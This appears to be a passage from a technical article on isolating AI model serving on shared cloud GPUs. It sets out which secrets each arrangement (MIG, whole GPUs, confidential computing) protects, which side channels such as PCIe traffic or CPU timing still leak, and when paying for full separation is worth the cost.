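| The text of prompts, but not the model's name or load | MIG, or a shared model service with a separate cache for each customer | The model's name, when it is busy and sometimes the output length |
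| Which model runs and when | A whole GPU, with the model and KV cache in GPU memory | When the model loads, from PCIe traffic |
| The same, for a model too large for the GPU's memory | A whole GPU and a separate memory controller | Transfers through a shared PCIe switch |
| Data or weights that the cloud operator must not see | Confidential computing on whole GPUs or a dedicated server | Activity that the host can time on the CPU |

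The table assumes that the operator follows each arrangement strictly. For example, MIG protects less if several customers' virtual machines share one instance, or if containers on Grace Hopper share one driver. Monitoring for unusual probes can help with any of these arrangements, but it can't replace separation when a single leak would do serious harm.

Some changes cost much less than extra hardware. A tenant can choose serving software with fused kernels and keep approval rules outside the model. An operator can apply separation only to tenants who offload models to host memory, so that they don't share a memory controller with unrelated tenants.

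Paying for separation makes most sense while a secret is valuable. A company testing an unannounced product might need only one-seventh of an H100, which it could rent as a MIG instance. If prices follow the share of the GPU, the whole card would cost about seven times as much. The company could rent the whole card in the months before the launch and move to the MIG instance once its choice of model is public.
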